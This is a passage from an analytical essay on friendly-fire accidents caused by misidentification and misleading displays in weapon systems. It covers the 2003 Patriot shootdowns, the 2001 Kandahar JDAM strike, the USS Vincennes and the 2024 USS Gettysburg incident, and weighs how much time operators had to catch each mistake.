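| 4,000 friends for each missile | 1.2% | 19% |
| No codes loaded | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| One friend for each missile | 98% | 99.9% |

The figure of 4,000 friendly aircraft comes from the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board compared some 41,000 coalition sorties with nine ballistic missile engagements and gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1. The ratio is only a rough guide to what a crew saw, because it counts sorties rather than tracks, and one aircraft may appear on several batteries' screens or none.

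The last row resembles the kind of war for which engineers first wrote part of Patriot's software. One of the main contractor's engineers told Hawley that the rules for automatic engagement came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been flying. When half the tracks are missiles, a track that both tests identify as a missile almost certainly is one, but the same result gives at best an even chance when only one track in a thousand is a missile.

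Even the 49 percent figure depends on the crew counting each piece of evidence once. A missing IFF reply is among Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as a missile, so the silence has already helped produce the missile icon. If the crew then sent another challenge, got no answer and treated this as fresh confirmation, it would multiply the odds by 50 a second time and arrive at 98 percent, even though a transponder without power cannot answer any challenge.

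### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams. The RAF recorded the time as 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

The Patriot battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The crew challenged the track by IFF and got no response. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) points out that Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement. The crew therefore made the decision to fire,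 acting on a false label from the software.

The RAF's board of inquiry found that the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that if the missile crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. McCarthy adds that the crew could have typed narrower criteria into the console if headquarters had sent them. If so, the Army could have corrected this fault before the war without new software.

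The battery's Mode 4 IFF interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The lack of a Mode 1 reply was therefore no evidence of whether the aircraft was friendly, as in the calculation above. The lack of a Mode 4 reply was evidence that it was hostile, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war generally, so this evidence was weaker than the crew may have supposed.

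The battery had no link of its own to headquarters, which probably explains both the missing Mode 1 codes and the crew's isolation. The board believed that the lack of a link might have made the codes harder to get. It also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They could have asked headquarters by voice through a neighbouring battery, but McCarthy judged this radio relay too slow to get an answer in the minute they had.

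The ground crew had tested ZG710's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft did not report ZG710 at all, so the lack of a logged fault does not prove that the transponder was working. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and the investigation had shown that the cockpit might not display certain failures of this kind.

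This indication fault on the aircraft left the crew relying on their switches. The navigator had checked at the proper times that these were in the right positions. But a switch position, like the signal to the relief valve at Three Mile Island, is only a command, and it did not show whether the transponder had power. The Tornado's crew could not use the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF because they did not know that theirs had failed. The board added that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading anyway.

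It is uncertain whether the Mode 1 codes would have saved the Tornado. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, and McCarthy describes them as a double-check on Mode 4. They could have served as one only if the transponder could still reply in Mode 1. A power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have been a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards assumed to be independent. It is unclear from the published summary which modes the suspected fault affected.

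British and American authorities emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's board also thought that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Most of the others concerned the battery, its rules and its training. Another was the approach route, which planners had drawn up without considering where Patriot batteries were and where their missiles were likely to fly.

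The British list is the more useful explanation. Some transponders will fail in any large air force, and the American finding does not explain why a single failure could kill two people. With tighter criteria or a working link to headquarters, the Tornado might well have landed safely despite its failed transponder.

### The F/A-18C, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to have each target checked a second time before firing. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This arrangement was in place when the next accident happened.

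On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s, one flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary of its investigation. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the aircraft, also judged it to be a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending.

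Each report made the others more believable, and the operators became, according to the summary, "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, and White was killed. Central Command did not explain why so many people had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

A second battery's report adds evidence only if it could have contradicted the first. In the illustrative calculation, silence and one profile match gave a 49 percent chance of a missile, and a second, independent match would raise it to 95 percent. But both batteries were watching the same sky with radars and software of the same type. If whatever caused a false match in the first battery was certain to cause one in the others, the chance would stay at 49 percent however many batteries agreed. The command centre was even less independent,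 because it started from the first battery's report.

Hawley, who led the Army's human-factors review after the war, gives a different account of the launch. He writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the system engaged as soon as a launcher became ready.

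| | Central Command's summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| **What the batteries saw** | An aircraft that they took for a missile | A false track with no missile behind it |
| **The order** | Launch two missiles | Bring the launchers to ready |
| **What fired** | A battery acting on a launch order | A battery in automatic mode, once a launcher was ready |

The two versions may describe the same order. Hawley himself calls the instruction tantamount to an order to engage, and an investigator who knew its effect might have recorded it as one. The difference still affects how much of the decision was automated. In Central Command's version, a person chose to fire at a supposed missile, whereas in Hawley's, a person unknowingly removed the last barrier to firing and the software fired without anyone choosing to. Central Command had the formal investigation, but only its summary is public. Hawley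 wrote from inside knowledge 14 years later, and his account explains more, including why an order could have an unintended effect.

### How two radars can create a missile

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed how the false track might have arisen. Each radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. In Postol's hypothesis, which MIT Technology Review reported, some batteries picked up signals from neighbouring batteries. Their computers would have turned these signals into false targets, which they then associated with real aircraft nearby.

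The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Postol's. Suppose battery A receives an echo of battery B's pulse from a friendly jet. A's computer measures the delay from A's own last pulse, so it calculates the wrong distance. A timing error of 10 microseconds shifts the jet's apparent position by 1.5 kilometres. If the timing of the two radars drifts by 10 microseconds every second, the false object appears to travel at 1.5 kilometres a second, as a short-range ballistic missile might. Designers can prevent much of this by giving each radar its own frequencies or pulse patterns, but these must differ enough between every pair of radars within reach of each other.

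*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, presents such "ghost tracks" as an established part of the F/A-18C accident. One of its two sources for this is a paper that Postol titled an informed guess. Hawley's statement about interference is stronger evidence because he worked on the Army's review, but he does not describe the mechanism. Interference is therefore the best available explanation of the false track, but Postol's account of how it worked remains unconfirmed.

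Postol said that two of the missiles that hit friendly aircraft had made large course corrections to reach them, when they should have been searching only a small area. This gives some further support to Hawley's belief that the crew never aimed at White's jet. Hawley thinks that the radar in the PAC-3 missile that killed White searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto the F/A-18 instead.

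On this account, a perfect transponder might not have saved White. There was no aircraft at the false track to answer an identification challenge, and the missile's seeker locked onto his F/A-18 after launch. Better identification would have protected the Tornado, which was a real aircraft that the system mislabeled. Protecting the F/A-18 may have required a radar that did not generate false missile tracks, or a seeker that rejected anything unlike its intended target.

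### The warnings before the war

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that disabled its radar. Nobody was hurt. Ding quotes a pilot who complained that Patriots were regularly locking onto friendly aircraft and that aircrews had no idea where the batteries were.

Ding counts all three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That overstates how often Patriot fired on friendly aircraft, because in the F-16 incident the F-16 fired on the battery. Hawley's count of two in 11, or 18 percent, is better, and it agrees with the Defense Science Board's nine engagements of real missiles plus the two aircraft. Patriot also had a great many opportunities to hit friendly aircraft. If each of the 41,000 sorties had passed each of about 60 Patriot units once, there would have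 been some 2.5 million encounters, and a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per encounter would have happened two or three times. The Defense Science Board made the same argument in general terms, writing of possible observations "in the millions".

Scharre and Ding disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the accidents. Scharre presents them as "normal accidents". According to this theory, some failures are inevitable over time in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, because they combine in ways nobody can fully predict. Ding replies that most of the individual weaknesses were known, and blames a procurement process that gathered operators' views too late to change the basic design.

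The evidence on the Tornado supports Ding's view. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it permanently.

For the F/A-18C, Ding concedes more to the other side, since the theory predicts interactions such as interference between radars. But there had been signs of this problem too. The television station CBS-11 reported on an Army briefing that Fort Bliss, then the home of the air-defence school, had put on its website by mistake. According to the briefing, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the information did not reach others who needed it. An article in the AI Incident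 Database quotes a journalist named Riggs, who was in a command post when operators saw what seemed to be incoming missiles. A technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot.

The two reports show that some crews had seen false missiles on their screens and that the warning was not passed on. Neither shows that anyone knew how two batteries and a command centre would reinforce each other's mistake. The Defense Science Board found the same failure to share information across the air defence as a whole. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar aircraft could not reliably combine their tracks into one picture, and a battery could be "very much alone".

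The Board also criticised a largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. Crews had learned to trust the software, and the Army later changed its procedures and training.

### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E jets were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, and a report in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Kuwaiti fighter pilots shot them down. If so, a pilot selected the targets and fired. Despite its resemblance to the 2003 shootdowns, the case would then belong with automated weapons only to the extent that a false track or label led the pilot to fire.

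As of early October 2026, neither government appears to have published investigation findings. The most important missing facts are whether anyone challenged the F-15Es by IFF, whether the aircraft replied, and whether a ground station had already labelled them hostile.

The number of aircraft lost gives a little evidence about the cause. At the illustrative failure rate of 2 percent, the chance that three particular transponders would all fail independently is 1 in 125,000. If missing IFF replies played any part, they are therefore much more likely to have had a shared cause, such as an old key in all three jets or missing codes on the Kuwaiti side. The replies may also have played no part, because a pilot who believes an attack is under way may fire without sending a challenge.

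## Displays that do not show the true state

The crew of the Tornado over Kuwait may have had no way to know that their transponder had failed, because the cockpit might not display that kind of failure. Indication faults are hard to catch because a false reading usually looks just like a true one, and a screen that has stopped receiving data can look like one showing an empty sky.

### Five kinds of indication fault

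Before an operator sees a reading, a sensor measures something, a circuit turns the measurement into a number, and a cable or radio link carries the number to a computer. The computer stores it under the name of the object it belongs to, and the screen displays whatever is stored. Faults along the way produce five kinds of false picture. The examples again use the invented airfield gun.

The display may show a wrong value because the sensor or its circuit is faulty. Many digital bearing sensors divide the circle into steps, say 4,096 of them, and send the step number as twelve binary digits. The first digit is worth 2,048 steps, or half a turn. If its wire breaks and the digit always reads 0, the readout shows a barrel pointing west at 270 degrees as pointing east at 90. The readout stays correct in the eastern half of the circle, so a technician who tests the gun only there will miss the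 fault.

The display may also show an old value as if it were current, because most screens keep the last value until a new one replaces it. If the radar loses a helicopter flying at 60 metres a second, the symbol is 1,200 metres from the aircraft after 20 seconds. Some software fills such gaps by moving the symbol at the last known speed and direction. This works well while the pilot flies straight. If the pilot turns back just after the radar loses contact, the helicopter and its symbol move apart at 120 metres a second, twice as fast as if the symbol had stood still.

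Sometimes a display does not warn the crew that a value is missing. For example, a console with one symbol for "friend" and another for "no reply" shows "no reply" both when a helicopter does not reply and when the gun's own interrogator is broken. To distinguish the two cases, the console needs a third symbol for "not working" and a self-test that triggers it.

Software can attach a correct value to the wrong object. It matches each IFF reply to a track by direction and distance, and an interrogator with a one-degree error in direction misplaces a reply by about 500 metres at a range of 30 kilometres. If a friendly helicopter and an enemy drone are 400 metres apart, the software may assign the helicopter's reply to the drone and leave the helicopter unidentified. This is strictly a sensing fault, since the label is wrong before it reaches the screen. It would be an indication fault if the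 computer's records were right but the operator asked for one object and read another's data.

The last kind is a silent return to default settings. A device that loses power restarts with default values, which are usually sensible, but this is dangerous if the operator had entered different values and is not told of the change. Suppose the gun's crew has marked a sector around the refuelling point where the gun must not fire, and the cabin then loses power for a second. If the computer restarts without any forbidden sectors, the crew will keep relying on a limit that no longer exists.

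### The GPS receiver near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force combat controller was directing air attacks on Taliban positions north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. He was on the ground with American Special Forces soldiers and Afghan allies, including Hamid Karzai, who soon became the country's leader. A B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM, a bomb that steers itself to coordinates with the help of satellite signals, and it exploded among the people it was meant to support. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, an official summary of that day's Pentagon briefing, put the toll at three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters killed and 19 American soldiers wounded.

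An explanation reached the public more than three months later. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, an article in the Washington Post, passed on an account by a senior defence official whom he did not name. The controller was using a portable satellite receiver that soldiers called a "plugger", and the official described these steps:

1. The controller calculated the latitude and longitude of the Taliban position in minutes and seconds, for an attack by a Navy F/A-18.
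2. A few minutes later, as the B-52 approached, he calculated the position again in decimal degrees, the form its crew needed, and recorded it.
3. The receiver's battery died, and he changed it.
4. The receiver came back on displaying the coordinates of its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do.
5. The controller took these for the target's coordinates and sent them to the bomber.

If this is right, no equipment failed. The receiver displayed an accurate position, the bomb went where its crew sent it, and people made every decision in between. The controller mistook one correct number for another, and the two would have looked similar. For example, if a target is at latitude 31.5083 degrees and a receiver is two kilometres north of it at 31.5263, the numbers differ only from the second decimal place. Loeb does not describe the screen, which may have carried a label that the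 controller overlooked.

A controller who had already written down the target's position would not have needed to read it off the screen again, so "recorded" may mean that he had stored it in the receiver. *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002), a retelling of the article published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, supports this reading. In that version, the battery died shortly after the controller had put the target's coordinates into the machine.

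There is little official evidence, and Central Command does not appear to have published a finding. Keeter reported that US Central Command and the Air Force had formed a team to review the bombing. When Loeb's article appeared, a Central Command spokesman would not comment because the investigation had "not cleared our review yet". Four days later, StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reported that "an analysis has confirmed" an operator error with the receiver. Its account follows the same steps as Loeb's, from the F/A-18 attack to the change of format, so it may rely on the same official and add no independent evidence.

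The bomb hit the controller's own position, which gives some support to the unnamed official's account. The obvious alternative explanation is that somebody confused the two ways of writing coordinates, but such a mistake could send a bomb almost anywhere and would hit the controller only by a remarkable coincidence. For example, a latitude of 31 degrees, 30 minutes and 30 seconds is 31.5083 in decimal degrees, and copying its digits as 31.3030 would send the bomb about 23 kilometres too far south. Somebody therefore almost certainly sent the American position to the bomber. The location of the crater can't establish why, and the only evidence for the battery explanation is still one anonymous witness.

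That witness called the error understandable and blamed training, because soldiers needed to know that the receiver "defaults to his own location". The same facts also support a complaint about the design. It is sensible for a navigation device to show its own position when switched on, but this receiver was also a targeting device, and for targeting that is the most dangerous default. If the receiver had come back on with an empty screen, the controller would have had to calculate the target's position again.

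### USS Vincennes and the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had attributed correct data to the wrong aircraft, and investigators could compare what the crew believed with what the ship's computers had recorded. The accident is relevant here for both reasons, although it was not friendly fire, since the victims were neither American nor allied.

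The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track objects and control missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Captain Will Rogers came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at his ship, and about seven minutes after take-off he authorised the firing of two missiles. Aegis tracked the aircraft and guided the missiles, but people identified the target and decided to fire.

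The Navy's formal investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the cruiser's Aegis data tapes. The airliner had climbed steadily to about 13,500 feet while sending a civilian IFF code. But in the last minutes, sailors in the cruiser's command centre had called out that it was descending. The ship also had an IFF reply of a kind associated with F-14s.

The investigators thought the IFF reply that the operator attributed to the airliner had probably come from a military aircraft at the Bandar Abbas airfield. To challenge an aircraft, an operator placed a small window over it on the screen, and the equipment picked up replies from that location. The window did not follow the aircraft. The operator apparently left it over Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, so the equipment picked up the military aircraft's reply instead.

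The airliner's track number was also misleading. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate Sides, which was also tracking it, used 4131. Ships that share tracks over a data link need a single number for each object, so the software merged the two records and kept 4131. According to later reconstructions, 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy aircraft about 110 miles away, which was descending. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he therefore got accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

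A hypothetical example shows how this could make a climbing aircraft appear to be diving. An operator looks up 4474 and reads 11,000 feet, the airliner's altitude. The software then reassigns the number to the distant Navy aircraft. The operator looks up 4474 again and reads that aircraft's altitude, 8,000 feet. Both readings are correct, but anyone who compares them will conclude that one aircraft has dropped 3,000 feet in a few seconds.

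Even an operator with the right number had to work out whether the airliner was climbing or descending. The console gave altitude as a figure, without an arrow or a rate of climb, and the large screens that the captain watched did not show altitude. The operator had to read the figure, remember it, read it again and subtract. Flight 655 climbed a little under 2,000 feet a minute on average, so readings five seconds apart would differ by only about 160 feet. The operator had to notice this difference while the ship's guns were firing and other tracks needed attention.

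Fogarty's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the errors were human. It attributed them to stress and the expectation of an attack, which had led people to unconsciously distort the data to fit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the finding but also wanted the displays to present altitude more clearly. Ding traced the Patriot accidents to designers who had heard from operators too late, and argues the same about the Vincennes.

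The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. A console that "worked as designed" could still be poorly suited to a crew under fire, because frightened people who have to do subtraction will sometimes get it wrong. But poor arithmetic alone cannot explain the accident. Careless errors should fall in both directions, and the next reading should correct most of them, whereas the sailors kept calling out lower and lower altitudes. Either they expected a descent, as the Navy concluded, or they were reading another aircraft's data. The reassigned number accounts well for the answer Rogers received, but it is less certain that the sailors calling out altitudes were also using the old number.

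### USS Gettysburg before the shots

The USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, also relies on Aegis. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking shipping and warships with drones and missiles. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired at two of the Truman's own F/A-18F fighters as they returned to land on the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other just missed the second jet.

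On 4 December 2025 the Navy released its investigation, which is 152 pages long according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on the Truman's deployment. Journalists have still quoted enough of it to make this one of the best-documented cases of a crew acting on a false picture.

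The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier Truman had practiced little together. Investigators found that the Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident, and that a joint exercise planned for ten days was cut to two because the Navy was short of supply ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg rejoined the group on 18 December, three days before the Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen.

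The cruiser took no part in planning that attack. The watch team in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return, or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times reports that the plan for defending the ships had neither been fully approved nor reached every unit involved.

The aircraft launched at about 5 p.m. on 21 December (times are apparently in Universal Time, three hours behind Yemen). Link 16, the military data network over which ships and aircraft report their position and identity, failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. In the meantime, the Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called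 his superiors to voice concern.

Several things went wrong at about the time the jets were returning. The watch in the combat information centre changed. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the cruiser's main radar, the SPY-1, because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and they restored it only shortly before the engagements. The cruiser's IFF system malfunctioned. An E-2D radar aircraft, which could have provided a second view from above, had trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier.

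The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. No published account attributes the team's mistake to software, so the system's part in the error was apparently limited to not labelling the jets as friendly.

### What the watch could see

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the finding that several members of the watch had described frequent, intermittent IFF faults. These included "stale IFF video", a failure to display replies in Mode 5 (the newest encrypted mode), and tracks that spiralled. The system also failed to match IFF replies with tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar measurements. Link 16 had also been unreliable for weeks. One of its problems involved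 the messages in which each aircraft reports its own position and identity.

The middle column below is an inference from how such equipment works, since the published passages list the faults without describing the screens.

| Fault that investigators listed | What it could do to the picture | Kind of indication fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | A friendly reply stays where the jet was some time ago | Old value shown as current |
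| Mode 5 replies not displayed | The jet answers, but no reply appears beside it | Missing value |
| IFF not matched with shared tracks | The reply and the track appear as two separate things | Missing value, or right value on the wrong object |
| Position reports lost from Link 16 | The jet's own report of who and where it is never appears | Missing value |

If only one of these systems fails, the crew can still recognise a friendly aircraft another way. If IFF fails, Link 16 can still identify the aircraft, and if both fail, continuous radar coverage lets the crew follow a jet from the carrier and back. On this night, all three were unreliable within a few hours of one another. The reduced radar coverage may have mattered most, because an unlabelled track that first appears close to the ship has no earlier history to distinguish it from a missile that has just come over the horizon.

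The Washington Times (2025) reported that members of the new watch did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. According to The War Zone, nobody had properly passed news of the system failures up the chain of command. Investigators therefore described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense also reported a finding that people at every level had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's equipment.

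The watch was much like a Patriot crew unaware that its IFF codes were missing. If there is one friendly aircraft for every missile, the earlier illustrative figures imply that an unanswered IFF query means a 98 percent chance that the track is a missile when the IFF equipment works, but only 50 percent when it does not. A crew unaware of the failure can feel almost certain that the track is a missile, although knowing about the failure would give it a strong reason to call the aircraft by radio or wait.

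Link 16 may also have misled the watch after it came back. The long outage ended more than two hours before the shots, and a sailor who heard that the network was working again could reasonably have assumed that it now showed every friendly aircraft. But a working network can still lack a particular jet's position report, and nothing on the screen shows that the report is missing. It is unclear from the published passages whether anyone made this assumption, though it would fit the investigators' phrase about a false belief.

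### Two missiles, and almost five minutes without an order

The Gettysburg fired its two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first F/A-18F, which had been refuelling other jets, watched the launch and assumed that the missile was chasing a drone. The missile then reached the top of its climb and turned towards them, and both men ejected before it struck.

The crew of the second jet had just refuelled from the first. They saw the first jet explode and then another missile turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and the two men considered ejecting, but he asked for "one more second". The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the sea. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet, which agrees with the crew's estimate, since the jet is about 60 feet long. The Washington Times reports instead that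 the missile deactivated before impact. Both accounts may be true if the crew saw the missile destroy itself or hit the water.

The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Business Insider reported that a Navy helicopter commander who saw one of the missiles told investigators there had been no warning before the shot.

The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a sign of the mistake, seeing "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, at 11:25 on something that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who was running the watch, did not order anyone to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so some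 of those present evidently tried to stop the shooting without an order.

The times do not suggest that the delay caused the second shot. The crew had launched both missiles by 11:26, about a minute after the first report. A very fast order might have prevented the second launch, and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found the admiral commanding the group should have stopped it. The remaining four minutes of the delay could have mattered only to the third jet and any others nearby. Something other than a cease-fire order from the battle watch captain kept the crew from firing at the third jet, and the published accounts do not explain what.

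At about the time of the first shot, at least one screen in the strike group showed a blue track, meaning friendly, for an object that the cruiser was treating as a missile. The correct identification had therefore reached part of the group, but the people who needed it either had not received it or had not noticed it.

### The captain and the equipment

The investigation judged that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain an accurate one. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident but failed to challenge what was happening.

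The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves out the equipment. It names three contributing factors: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors speaking up firmly when they see a mistake), and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Aviationist went further and stated that no mechanical failures had contributed, although its own account lists a malfunctioning IFF system and a faulty radar on the E-2D. The investigation does not support that statement, since a passage quoted in The War Zone includes the ship's deficient IFF and the problem with Link 16 position reports among the circumstances behind the verdict.

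That passage also explains how the investigators could blame both the captain and the equipment. They counted the faults among the things he was able to understand and compensate for, so the faults did not excuse him. In their view, a captain whose identification equipment keeps failing should demand more evidence before he fires, because an "unknown" label then means very little.

The equipment faults explain why the jets lacked a friendly label, but not why the team went from "unknown" to "cruise missile", when the Truman's aircraft were known to be in the air that night and jets regularly return to a carrier. A jet slowing down to land should also have been moving at a different speed from a cruise missile, although the published accounts do not give the speeds shown on the screen. The missile would probably not have been fired if either the equipment had worked or the captain had waited.

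The record of the rest of the fleet is a further argument for the verdict. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how Aegis worked with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the board, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting such deficiencies. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting. Business Insider described the Gettysburg's shootdown as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the campaign. If many ships had the same defect and only one destroyed a friendly jet, the defect was not enough by itself to cause the shootdown. The comparison is limited, because few of those ships can have faced the same combination of a watch change, a landing helicopter and an unfamiliar plan.

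How much the captain knew is the hardest point to judge. If nobody had properly reported the failures, he could not have allowed for a malfunction that had just begun. But Link 16 and IFF had been failing for weeks, and Business Insider reported that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to exchange data with other units early in the deployment. He probably knew that his identification equipment was generally unreliable, but perhaps not that it was failing at that moment. Knowing that it was generally unreliable is enough to justify some of the criticism, which also applies to his superiors. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group's equipment and proficiency.

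Press accounts differ on how the captain's command ended. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him in January 2025. The Washington Times wrote that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy removed him for cause.

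## What operators can catch, and in how much time

Investigators concluded that the watch on the Gettysburg had enough time and information to avoid firing at its own jets. The soldiers at Lohatla probably had about two seconds. Both weapons had people at the controls, but a person can prevent such an accident only if the weapon allows enough time to notice the mistake and stop it.

### A time budget

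To stop a mistaken shot, a person has to do five things. Suppose the screen of the invented airfield gun labels the returning helicopter a drone. The operator has to:

1. *Perceive* the track and its label.
2. *Doubt* the label, perhaps because the track is following the base's usual approach route.
3. *Check* it against something that does not depend on the label, such as a radio call to the control tower.
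4. *Decide* whether the answer is a good enough reason to hold fire.
5. *Act*, by keeping off the trigger, cutting the power or telling someone else to stop.

Designers can measure and shorten most of these steps. It is harder to get an operator to doubt the label, and an operator who never doubts it will not check it, even with plenty of time.

The step times below are illustrative. For the gun, the time available assumes a steady turn through 90 degrees at 60 degrees a second. For the battery, it is the British inquiry's figure for the Tornado. For the cease-fire, it is roughly the interval between the first sign of a mistake and the second launch in the Gettysburg incident.

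| Step | A gun swings towards its neighbour | A battery sees a missile approaching | A command centre orders a ship to cease fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | 0.5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Doubt | 0.3 s | 10 s | 15 s |
| Check | none | 30 s | 30 s |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Act | 0.3 s | 5 s | 20 s |
| **Time needed** | 1.3 s | 55 s | 85 s |
| **Time available** | 1.5 s | 60 s | 60 s |

The gunner in this example just succeeds, but only by watching the barrel the whole time. By then the barrel has turned 78 degrees, and a gun with Lohatla's rate of fire has fired about 12 shells. The published accounts don't give the speed at which the Lohatla gun turned. At twice the assumed speed, it would have pointed along the line in three-quarters of a second, before anyone could react. Releasing the trigger also won't stop the gun if the contacts in the firing circuit have welded together. A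 supervisor may therefore shorten the burst from a runaway gun, but can't be relied on to prevent it.

A Patriot crew has longer, although accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on how long. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives about one minute for the crew's decision and three minutes, including the interceptor's flight, from when the software classified the aircraft as a missile to its destruction. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the US Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than 10 seconds. That figure appears in a sentence about ballistic missiles, but the software had not labelled the Tornado as one, so Hawley may have counted only the last part of the decision or confused two cases. The one-minute figure is more reliable because it comes from the formal British inquiry into the accident. It also fits the 10 to 60 seconds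 that *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, allows for verifying and identifying a target.

A crew with 10 seconds can do little more than read the label, while a crew with a minute can make one check. If that check takes 40 seconds instead of 30, the battery in the table runs out of time. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado faced this problem because it could ask headquarters only through a slow voice relay.

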